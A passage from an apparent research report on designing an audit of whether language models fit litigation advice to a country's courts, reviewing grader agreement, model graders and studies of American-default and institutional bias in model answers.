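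In practice the tester doesn't have to guess ρ, and can instead resample whole disputes, as suggested earlier for *Place Matters*:

1. Draw ten disputes at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keep every country and run that belongs to each.
2. Recalculate both rates and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

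*evalci* (2026), a free software library, resamples groups of related answers in this way. Resampling single answers would treat 20 runs of one prompt as 20 separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. Correcting for this can change a study's conclusions. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political slant in models, the large effects remained after the correction, but several small ones did not.

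Ten disputes are too few even for this method. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model for small sets of grouped questions. With 50 disputes and 20 runs per prompt, the full five-country design would produce 23,000 answers per model.

Resampling disputes also does not correct errors in a country's reference answers. Each country appears in four of the ten pairs, so poor answers from the Nigerian panel would affect 40% of the results. Recalculating the rates with each country left out in turn would show whether the findings depend on any one country.

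### Agreement between graders

Two people should grade some of the same answers without seeing each other's marks. Their raw agreement can look impressive when most marks are the same. Suppose two graders check whether delay is a reason for the route in 100 answers. Both say yes to 10 and no to 80, and they split the other 10 evenly. They agree on 90%, but each said no 85% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

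κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had said yes to half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

A kappa of 0.8 between graders can be too low for this audit. Suppose models recommend each of two possible routes half the time, and each grader misreads a random 5% of answers. Kappa would be about 0.81, but two answers that recommend the same route would be graded as different 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If the tester used one answer per prompt, grading errors alone could produce almost all of the 10% false-change rate. Grading many runs of each prompt reduces this problem.

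Testers should report kappa for each item on the scoring sheet. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to people with psychosis, agreement between model graders and human experts ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, and was highest on whether the reply failed to refer the person for help. Graders will probably agree more on "does the answer mention legal aid?" than on "is delay a reason for the route?"

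### Can a language model do the grading?

Few audits could pay people to read 23,000 answers, so testers will want a model to grade most of them. But the grader may share the bias being tested. If it grades by English court conditions, it could approve "sue" for a customer in Lagos for the same reason that the chatbot recommended it. None of the studies below tested graders on court conditions, but several tested them on other judgments that vary between countries.

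In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people in or from 12 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria, to judge whether short AI conversations showed faults such as political bias. Four models then judged the same conversations. The best model's marks had a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the majority marks of each country's graders, but the models' marks tended towards a single typical view and varied less between countries than people's did.

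This is a reason to be cautious about using model graders across countries, but it doesn't prove national bias. Each country had only five graders, and agreement among them ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France, with 0.15 in the United Kingdom and 0.13 in India. With agreement as low as India's, there may be no shared national view for a model to match. Each country's graders also saw conversations written for that country, so some of the variation may come from the conversations.

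In the Thai bar study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the 15 exam answers, and none reproduced the strict examiner's marks on the disputed question. A tester who chose the grader that best matched the majority would lose the minority view, which the range of reference answers is meant to keep. Adding more model graders would not have helped, since all 26 missed that view.

Models grade better when they check an answer against a written standard. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model graders agreed with people (kappas of 0.72 and 0.73) on whether a response matched a documented cultural norm. Nagl reports that on German public-law exams, GPT-5's weighted kappa with the instructor rose from 0.58 to 0.91 when it was given a sample solution and a grading scheme. The same material lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, so testers have to check each grader. Even with a written standard,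 a grader can be far too lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish procurement exam. According to Nagl, it gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three AI-written judgments that the human committee had failed with 8 to 37.

The evidence supports giving a model grader narrow tasks, such as copying out the sentence that mentions delay and naming the recommended route. Ordinary software can then compare these with the court's figures and the experts' range. The grader should not decide whether suing is "good advice for Nigeria". Most items can be graded without knowing the country, so the tester can replace its name with "Country A".

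The tester can also check the grader for this bias by giving it the same answer twice, once labelled Italy and once England. If the grader finds a different route or number of conditions in the two copies, the country's name is affecting its marks. The tester should still have people grade a random sample from every country, and report kappa for each. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) shows why an overall figure is not enough. Its model graders' scores for AI-written stories tracked the ratings of some African communities well, but no grader was consistent across all five.

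## Which country's courts do models assume when none is named?

People asking whether to sue often don't say where they live. If the builder's customer leaves it out, a model can ask her, compare several countries, keep to general principles or answer for one country. Answering for one country is the riskiest, especially if the model doesn't name the country.

No published audit appears to have measured which country's courts models assume when someone asks about suing. Three 2026 studies of related questions suggest that models answering in English mostly use American rules when they commit to one country, and none shows a British default.

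### Sixty prompts in English and Chinese

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 prompts about taxes, employment, public services and other matters on which countries' rules differ. Each was a short noun phrase, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and named no country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher wrote matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese.

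Four of the seven models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). The oldest, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from July 2024, and the newest date from 2026. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: no added instruction; an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise; and an instruction to give only its single best answer. One annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by hand without seeing which model had written them.

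| Instruction | Prompt language | United States | China | Another country or region | Several countries | General principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
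| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

The table combines the results for all seven models. Wang and Suresh published the 74.5% and 53.3% figures, and the others follow from their separate results for American and Chinese developers.

Models from American developers used a US framework for 29.2% of English prompts when given no added instruction. Nearly all their other answers compared countries or stayed general. Adding an instruction to give one answer roughly tripled the share of answers that used a US framework across all seven models, even though the instruction contained no information about where the user lived.

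The language of the prompt seems to matter more than the developer's nationality. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese developers' models used a US framework 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the American developers' models. A woman in Milan who asks in Mandarin about her missing builder could therefore get advice about Chinese courts.

All seven models used a US framework more often in English and a Chinese one more often in Chinese, whatever the instruction. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25.0% of English prompts, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for 53.9%. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the original label on 83.3% (kappa = 0.78), so the main pattern probably doesn't depend on one person's judgment.

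The study is less informative about lawsuits. None of its 60 prompts concerns suing anyone, and the closest are about administrative appeals, consumer complaints and legal aid. Prompts written as noun phrases also read like encyclopedia headings, so comparing countries is a natural response. A user who asks "Should I sue him?" wants a decision, which may push a model towards one country even without an instruction to give a single answer. If so, the American share for the builder dispute could be closer to 74.5% than to 23.6%, but nobody has tested this.

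A few of the English prompts may also have hinted at the United States through the spellings "labor" and "defense" and terms such as "antitrust" and "public transportation". This affects only a handful of the 60, so it is unlikely to explain most of the result.

The labels also don't distinguish answers that opened by saying they covered American law from answers that mentioned an American agency without explanation. A customer in Bologna could disregard the first kind, but might not notice the problem with the second.

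An answer labelled as general principles could still assume that courts work well, as the earlier invented answer did by leaving out the six-year wait. So the large share of general answers is not evidence that models avoid assumptions about court conditions.

### American answers in other languages

A question in Italian or Korean gives a model a strong hint about the country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give American answers anyway. They wrote 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", translated them into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places. They put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

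Some American answers are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age in their data is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right. Their measure allows for this:

US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share of correct local answers that match the US answer

The bias score is the average of the scores for the 11 languages other than English. Across all models, 50% of responses included the US answer, compared with 26% expected from matches alone, which gives a bias of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

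Most of this came from models adding unnecessary American facts to correct local ones, which they did in 17.5% of responses. For example, a model asked in Korean about "my" phone code gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

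In another 8.7%, several countries shared the language and the model preferred an option that matched the American one. For example, when asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it might give 911, which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain.

In the builder dispute, if an answer in Italian described the Italian procedure and then mentioned American small claims courts, the customer could ignore the extra sentence. But an answer that described only the American procedure would give her nothing she could use. The overall score of 0.24 counts both kinds of answer, so it overstates how often a user would be left without a local answer.

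US bias also depended on the subject. For questions about the state and country, 40.6% of responses included the US answer, compared with an expected 10.3%, a bias of 0.304. For law, the figures were 58.9% and 53.8%, a bias of 0.052. The law result offers limited reassurance about legal advice because the category had just three questions, on jaywalking fines, paid holiday and pepper spray. Two of them are yes-or-no questions, so the US answer was often correct locally too, which made bias harder to detect.

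Dividing each score by its maximum possible value adjusts for this. Law's score is then about 11% of its maximum and state and country's about 34%, so law still does better, but by a factor of three instead of six. Neither category covered courts. The state and country questions ranged from parental leave to the shape of a stop sign, so that category's score of 0.304 is not an estimate of how often models assume American court conditions.

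The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash did the grading. People agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 80 judgments, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, gave almost identical scores for the US bias of the models tested.

The American default also persisted when Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with the country stated in the prompt. Among models that got more than 70% of answers right on this version, the more accurate ones tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes.

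### Silent defaults in answers to real questions

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested for defaults that users can't see. They collected 3,077 English-language questions that people had asked chatbots, 247 of them legal, and graded new answers from four models. An answer failed for US bias if the question gave no hint of a country and the answer presented American agencies, dollar amounts or legal rules as if they applied everywhere. It passed if it clearly said that the information was American or told the user to check local rules.

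They separated factual questions from analytical ones, which ask for judgment or advice. "Should I sue?" would be an analytical question. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed.

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
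| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | – | 10.2 | – |

These rates are much lower than Wang and Suresh's, but the two studies counted different things. Wang and Suresh used only prompts whose answers depended on the country, while the total here includes many real questions whose answers did not, such as those about nutrition or relationships. The study of real questions also gives no separate US-bias rate for legal questions, which could be much higher.

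Web search did not reliably reduce the failure rate, which fell only for Gemini and roughly doubled for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers tested only decreases for statistical significance, so the increases may be partly due to chance.

The grading is a bigger problem. Two people who labelled a sample for US bias had a kappa of only 0.28, which rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. The model that graded the full set matched the human labels on 83% of 31 answers. Its mistakes could be about as common as the failures it was counting, so small differences between models mean little. The study is better evidence that models sometimes assume a US setting without saying so than of how often they do it.

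### Signs of each country in litigation advice

To measure which country models assume in the builder dispute, graders need a list of signs to look for in the answers. *CrossLex* (2026), which tests legal reasoning about China, California and Germany, already uses lists of forbidden terms to catch one place's law appearing in an answer about another. Ceron and colleagues' list of American signs includes regulators, dollar amounts and at-will employment, but little specific to lawsuits.

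Both of these invented answers respond to the prompt with no country. The first assumes the United States:

> Send him a demand letter. If he doesn't pay, file in small claims court, but check your state's limit first. If you can show fraud, ask for punitive damages too.

The second assumes the United Kingdom:

> Send him a letter before action. If he doesn't pay within 14 days, you can claim online. Citizens Advice can help you with the forms.

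Neither answer names a country, and both recommend suing, so a grader who recorded only the recommended route would miss the difference between them. A customer in Lagos could not use Citizens Advice, and a customer in Bologna has no state limit to check.

Many of the obvious signs are less distinctive than they look.

| Sign | Suggests | Why it may mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contingency fee (the lawyer takes a share of what the client wins) | United States | Lawyers elsewhere charge this way too, including those in the Mexican study |
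| Each side pays its own lawyer | United States | This is also the usual result in English small claims |
| Punitive damages (extra money to punish the defendant) | United States | Some other countries allow them in limited cases |
| A state's small claims limit | United States, if in dollars | India and Nigeria also have states |
| Letter before action | United Kingdom | Lawyers in other countries with English-based law may use the phrase |
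| Citizens Advice | United Kingdom | New Zealand has a service with a similar name |
| Ombudsman | United Kingdom, if the answer names a British scheme | Many countries have ombudsmen |
| The loser pays the winner's costs | United Kingdom | Much of Europe has a similar rule |

Advice that mentions a small claims limit does not necessarily assume a US court. The January 2020 terms of a legal advice service from Which?, a British consumer organisation, give limits of £10,000 in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland. Applying the loser-pays rule could even be a mistake for an English customer, because the winner of a small claim there can usually recover court fees but not a lawyer's bill.

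Graders could therefore record a country when an answer names one of its institutions or contains at least two weaker signs of that country. They should also record whether the answer states its assumption. No study has tested this list on litigation advice, so a lawyer from each country should check it before anyone uses it.

A model that assumes American courts could make a customer too willing or too reluctant to litigate. A Canadian lawyer writing on Mondaq gives the example of a chatbot that values an accident claim at $1 million because it relies on American settlements. That could lead someone to refuse a fair offer. Assuming American legal costs could discourage people from suing in countries where it costs less.

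### Has anyone shown a British default?

None of the three studies shows a British default. Ceron and colleagues could not have detected one, because they checked only for American assumptions. Mor-Lan and colleagues' main measure has the same limit, but they also compared countries that share a language, including the United Kingdom. Among English-speaking countries, they describe the United States as over-represented and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia as under-represented, and they list the United Kingdom in neither group. They did not include India or Nigeria among the English-speaking countries.

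Wang and Suresh put the United Kingdom under the same label as every other place outside the United States and China. With no added instruction, five of 420 English answers had this label, so at most 1.2% assumed the United Kingdom. With the instruction to give one answer, the limit is 16.0%. The United Kingdom was clearly not the main default on these questions. Its real share is probably lower, because the label also covers the European Union, and some prompts were about value-added tax and data protection, which may have led models to assume EU law.

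Older evidence from Britain also suggests that models default to American law. The Open University asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard six questions of the kind its free law clinic receives, on family, employment, consumer and housing law. The first answers were often based on American law, often with no indication of this. This test is the closest to the builder dispute, but the findings don't include a count of answers based on American law. The chatbots are also long out of date, since Stuff (2024) republished the findings in June 2024.

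A more recent British test included almost the same dispute. Which? asked about a customer's rights "if a builder does a bad job or keeps my deposit", and criticised Gemini for advising people to withhold money. According to UKTN (2025), the test covered six AI tools, and some answers did not make clear that rules differ between parts of the UK. That suggests some answers assumed the UK, but it does not show that the tools do so by default, because other questions were about British matters such as ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, and an app may have known that the tester was in Britain.

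Models might still assume British courts when the user writes in British English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found that models mostly wrote American English by default. Asking for British English moved them towards British wording but did not always remove the American preference. The study measured only wording, so it does not show whether the law in an answer would change too.

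The word "builder" in the prompt may hint at Britain even with no country named, because Americans would more often call someone who redoes bathrooms a "contractor". The tester should run the prompt with each word and label British answers separately. If the model mentions Citizens Advice when the prompt says "builder", it is inferring location from dialect. That could mislead a customer in Lagos or Delhi, because British conventions are also common in Nigerian and Indian English.

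### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the American default. None is established, and more than one could be right.

One possible reason models assume American courts is the text they learn from. Wang and Suresh suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" often appear near the names of American agencies, so a model asked about income tax in English tends to continue with American rules. Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British forms of the same words in six large collections of training text and found the American forms more common in all six. For spelling, the American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. This offers some indirect support, though a text with American spelling may have nothing to do with American courts.

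US bias may also come from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, in which developers use example answers and people's ratings of responses. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after this stage and found more US bias afterwards in every model family they tested. The trained versions also listed more possible answers to each question, and the models with the largest increase in answers had the largest rise in US bias. Developers may therefore be rewarding thorough answers, and models may be making them more thorough by adding the United States as an example.

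This is the most direct evidence for any of the causes, but it doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the rest of the later training. It also explains why models add American facts better than it explains why they replace local facts with American ones.

A third possible explanation is hidden localisation, in which a company's hidden instructions may refer to the user's country or language. Wang and Suresh could not rule this out for the models they reached through company services. But they found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models, which they ran on their own system without any company's instructions. Hidden localisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could matter more in chat apps.

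The American default may also be a reasonable guess about who is asking. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that answers tended to favour countries with more speakers of the question's language, and the United States has far more English speakers than Britain. This could explain why models assume American courts when asked in English, but not when asked in Korean.

A tester could separate some of these causes by running two versions of an openly available model on their own computer, one from before its assistant training and one from after, and giving both the builder prompt. Signs of assuming American courts in the earlier version would point to the original training text, and an increase in the later version would point to the assistant training. Running the app test described earlier from several countries would show whether location also matters.

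## Do answers change with the courts when the country is named?

No published study appears to have tested whether language models change their litigation advice to fit the courts of a named country. Searches of general, Indian and Bangladeshi research found none that scores legal advice on delay, cost, legal aid or corruption, or checks whether the recommended route changes with these conditions. The searches did not target work from Nigeria, Kenya, Brazil or the Philippines, so a study could exist there. *Place Matters* named the city in every prompt but asked about what the law says. The nearest evidence comes from general tests of legal answers, moral judgements about dealing with officials, ratings of press freedom, and medicine.

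### Legal tests that grade practical advice

The closest scoring system comes from *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI's test of professional reasoning. It contains 500 legal and 600 financial tasks collected from 182 professionals. The tasks span 114 countries, and 47% of the legal ones represent non-expert users. Some tasks involve a real decision, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate.

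For each task, an expert wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. The categories of legal criteria include practical utility and procedural correctness. For the builder dispute, an invented example would be "warns that a claim in this court takes about six years", with a weight of 6. This criterion would measure whether an answer mentions the delay. Some of the 9,092 real criteria may do the same. They are public, so a researcher could search them for references to delay, cost and enforcement.

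No published score separately measures how well models account for court conditions. The best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on all the legal tasks and 0.37 on the hardest half. Models did better on practical utility than on most other categories, but an answer can be practical without mentioning the courts, for example by listing clear next steps. Akyürek and colleagues also did not set the same dispute in several countries, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model gives the same advice everywhere. The leading models tested, such as GPT-5, date from 2025.

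*Grahak-Nyay* (Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian consumer-complaints chatbot built for almost the same customer. The chatbot runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, and looks up answers in a collection of Indian consumer law. It follows India's two-level system, in which customers first complain to the company and then go to a government body. Legal experts rated it more helpful and concise than ChatGPT and Claude 3.5, and about as accurate. They rated only those three qualities, so an answer could get full marks without mentioning delay or cost.

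One published exchange shows that such marks can miss a failure to warn about delay. A user whose builder had not handed over a flat asked for past judgments that might help. The chatbot described three, including one in which the buyer won compensation after a delay of nearly seven years, and offered to explain how to file a complaint or draft a legal notice. It did not say how long a complaint would take. The reference number of the compensation case appears to show that it was filed in 2013 and decided in 2022, which would be a nine-year wait, but the chatbot did not point this out.

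The chatbot's route also came largely from its developers. A very similar prompt in *HalluDetect* (2025) instructs an Indian consumer chatbot to offer "soft remedies" if the user does not want legal action, to offer a draft legal notice if the user is considering it, and to mention the National Consumer Helpline. This may well be good advice in India. But if the same model told an English customer to sue and an Indian one to call the helpline, the difference would reflect the instructions and would not show that the model had taken Indian courts into account.

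### Real questions from Bangladesh

Bangladesh would be a good place to test whether advice fits the courts. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025) describe high fees, millions of unresolved cases and about 40,000 lawyers for more than 165 million people. They collected 250 questions posted between January and May 2025 in "Know Your Rights", a Facebook group with over 200,000 members where verified lawyers reply. The most common subjects were family and property law.

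The researchers asked four models questions in Bengali. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Bangladeshi lawyers each scored the answers to 50 of the questions on a five-point scale for factual accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity. The table gives the average across all four criteria and the score for completeness, the criterion most likely to reflect missing practical advice.

| Model | Average, graded by Gemini | Average, graded by lawyers | Completeness, graded by Gemini | Completeness, graded by lawyers |
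| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.61 | 4.25 | 2.94 | 4.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.77 | 3.96 | 2.94 | 3.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.27 | 3.55 | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.18 | 3.38 | 2.22 | 3.19 |

No criterion covered practicality. The study's description of its method includes legal appropriateness and safety as a criterion, but the published scores have conciseness in its place. The missing criterion would have been more relevant because it concerned whether a user could safely rely on the advice.

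The prompt also discouraged practical advice. It instructed each model to act as a Bangladeshi legal expert "with knowledge of Bangladeshi Penal Codes", cite the relevant laws and answer in five sentences or fewer. A model that followed these instructions would have little room to explain that a case might take years or that the user might not find a lawyer. Leaving out these points would therefore be weak evidence of what the model would tell someone who simply asked for help.

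Aftahee and colleagues describe the lawyers' original Facebook replies as informal comments with practical guidance, and the models' answers as more like legal memos. They warn that graders may have preferred the memos for looking thorough, even where a lawyer's comment would have been more useful. This is the most relevant finding for litigation advice, although it comes from a discussion of the study's limitations and has no score. A researcher could test it by marking both sets of replies against the five court conditions, since the lawyers have already written the local answers.

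Gemini and the lawyers disagreed most about completeness. Gemini gave GPT-4.1 Mini 2.94 and the lawyers gave it 4.33, so they had different ideas of what a complete answer contains. Gemini also ranked a Gemini model first, while the lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 Mini. The gap between those two models was statistically significant only in the lawyers' grades.

Some of the study's details are unreliable. For example, the published numbers of questions on each subject add up to 223 instead of 250. The models were also old by October 2026. Llama 3 70B came out in April 2024, and the newest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, came out in April 2025. The study is reasonable evidence that these models knew some Bangladeshi law, but it can't show whether their advice changes with the courts, because every question was about the same country.

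### The driver who pays the officer

One study varies what people can expect from officials and courts, though it measures moral judgement instead of advice. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked whether a language reflects the institutions its speakers live with. If Bengali texts contain more stories about bribing officials than Danish texts do, a model might judge bribery less harshly in Bengali.

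In one of the stories, a police officer stops a driver late at night and wrongly claims that the driver ran a red light. The driver can pay the officer now or contest the charge in court. In the explicit version, the driver knows that contesting such charges is "costly, time-consuming, and rarely successful". In the ambiguous version, contesting takes time and money, outcomes vary, and it is unclear how this case would go. The driver pays the officer in both versions, and the model rates how acceptable that is from 1 to 5.

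Powdthavee wrote 15 such pairs, on bribes, protests, whistleblowing, favouritism and tax evasion. Nine other stories, such as one about lying to a friend to get out of a party, had nothing to do with institutions and served as controls. The languages were Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. The corresponding countries' scores on Transparency International's corruption index, where higher means less perceived corruption, ranged from 89 for Danish to 23 for Bengali. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3, which were between one and two years old by October 2026.

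An earlier round of 48,128 ratings, which used only explicit stories and controls, showed no sign of the predicted effect. Ratings differed between languages about as much for the stories about institutions as for the controls, and the language of the prompt explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

The second round added the ambiguous stories. For each story, Powdthavee measured how much the average ratings varied across the nine languages. He also used a combined measure of corruption, rule of law and press freedom to check whether pairs of languages with very different institutions had very different ratings. The table gives the main results. A p-value below 0.05 is significant at the usual 5% level.

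| Prediction | Result | p-value | When the test was chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Languages differ more on ambiguous stories than on explicit ones | In the predicted direction | 0.086 | In advance, as the main test |
| Languages differ more on ambiguous stories than on controls | Supported | 0.007 | In advance, as a secondary test |
| Languages differ more on explicit stories than on controls | Not supported | 0.142 | In advance, as a secondary test |
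| On ambiguous stories, ratings differ more between languages with more different institutions | Correlation of 0.16 | 0.206 | In advance |
| The same, leaving out Chinese | Correlation of 0.52 | 0.033 | After seeing the results |
| That correlation is higher for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones | 0.16 against −0.28 | 0.036 | In advance |

Among the ambiguous stories, the driver's had the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.25 in the explicit version. On ambiguous stories about officials who demand payment, models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. But Hindi was the most permissive language overall without having the worst corruption score, so institutions can't explain the whole pattern.

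The last result in the table is weaker than it looks. The published test statistic matches a calculation that treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent, although each language appears in eight of them. The correlation for explicit stories also went from 0.38 in the first round to −0.28 in the second, which was meant to repeat the same condition. If that correlation can move so far by chance, a difference of 0.44 between explicit and ambiguous stories is not very convincing. Powdthavee acknowledges that the positive findings rest mainly on the secondary comparison and on the analysis without Chinese, which needs a new study to confirm it.

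He suggests that words about bribery or corruption trigger the models' safety training, which makes their answers similar in every language. A simpler possible explanation is that the explicit story states how contesting the charge usually turns out, while the ambiguous one leaves the model to guess. Those guesses could differ between languages even if safety training played no part. Translation may also have contributed, because GPT-4o did most of the translating.

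The comparison between the two versions of the driver's story is more useful for litigation advice, though Powdthavee treats it as a side issue. The versions differ mainly in what the driver can expect from contesting the charge, so they are almost matched prompts about court conditions. A model that took account of those conditions might find the payment more acceptable when contesting rarely works. Across the 15 pairs, however, average ratings did not differ systematically between the two versions.

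This is at most weak evidence that models give such facts little weight. Only some of the pairs involve a court or a formal appeal, and a model may reasonably think that bribery is wrong however bad the courts are. The models also weren't asked what the driver should do, so a model could rate the payment 2 out of 5 in both versions and still give different advice, such as to contest the charge in one and to accept the fine and report the officer in the other.

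The stories also leave the country unnamed, and language is a rough substitute for it. Swahili speakers live in several countries with different courts, and English speakers in many more. The builder's customer in Lagos would probably write in English, so it would not help her even if the advice changed greatly with the language of the question.

### Do models judge institutions too harshly?

A model could also make the opposite error and adjust its advice too much because it underrates a country's courts. No study has measured this, but researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two Italian universities found that models assess another institution negatively.

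In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) asked six models the 117 survey questions behind Reporters Without Borders' annual World Press Freedom Index. They asked each question about each of 180 countries, for example what influence the government has over a media outlet's editorial board "in Uruguay". They collected the answers in early 2025, converted them to scores out of 100 and compared them with the 2024 index.

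| Model | Share of countries scored below the index | Average difference from the index, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 97% | −16.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 96% | −16.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | −16.0 |
| Falcon 180B | 89% | −16.6 |
| Mistral Large | 87% | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 71% | −5.6 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 71% to 93%, but its detailed results reach 97%. Changing the order of the multiple-choice options made no significant difference in a sample of 22 countries.

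This makes over-adjustment more plausible, because the country was named and the models were too pessimistic about how an institution works there. A model that underrated courts in the same way might tell the customer in Bologna that suing is hopeless. But the survey covered the press, and a model could be wrong about journalists and right about judges. The models also answered survey questions instead of giving advice, and a low rating of an institution need not affect which route a model recommends. The index largely summarizes expert opinion, so a gap between it and the models' answers is clearer evidence of disagreement with those experts than of factual error.

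The models also underrated press freedom most where it was greatest, which is the reverse of what the argument about stereotypes would predict. On average, the gap grew by about a quarter of a point for each extra point on the index, so it would be about ten points wider for a country scoring 80 than for one scoring 40. If the same held for courts, the models would underrate Denmark's the most, and over-adjustment would be less of a risk for customers in Lagos or Delhi than for those in Copenhagen.

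Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries can report attacks on the press openly, which fills the models' training text with criticism, while censorship keeps similar criticism out of print elsewhere. A tendency to choose middle options when unsure may also explain part of the pattern. It would pull every country's score towards the middle of the scale, lowering the scores of the freest countries most. This would explain why the gap widens, but not why nearly all the scores were too low.

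If the explanation about censorship is right, models could make the opposite mistake about corrupt courts. English newspapers complain freely about county court delays, while reporters in some other countries risk prison for writing about a judge who takes bribes. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, finding that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. A customer who asks in such a language might be told that her courts are fair and efficient, and sue when she should settle. This finding too is about governments in general, and it concerns the language of the prompt, not the country named in it.

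Five of the six models also rated their developers' home country more favorably than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek scored China nearly 20 points above the index. Gemini and ChatGPT, both American, gave the United States an advantage of 8 to 10 points relative to their own generally low scores. An audit of litigation advice should therefore include models from several countries, in case American models also rate American courts more favorably.

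A tester could check whether this applies to courts by asking models for the disposition time in each European country and comparing the answers with CEPEJ's figures, which, unlike press freedom scores, come from court records. If models consistently overestimated waits and also advised against suing more often than local lawyers did, that would be much better evidence of over-adjustment.

### A comparison from medicine

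Unlike the legal tests, a medical test called HealthBench checks whether models adapt their advice to local conditions. OpenAI published it in 2025, with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading a model's replies. One of its seven themes is global health, which, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), tests whether a model can adapt to different healthcare settings, especially where resources, norms and diseases differ.

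Telling the builder's customer to sue in a court that takes six years is much like telling a patient to have a scan when the nearest scanner is 300 kilometres away. Another HealthBench theme covers whether a model asks for important details that are missing. In the legal case, the model would ask the customer where she lives before recommending a course of action.

HealthBench's overall score combines all seven themes, so a high score does not show that a model adapts to local resources. Only the separate global health score is relevant to that, and even it would not show that a model changes its advice between countries unless the benchmark presented the same patient in each country.

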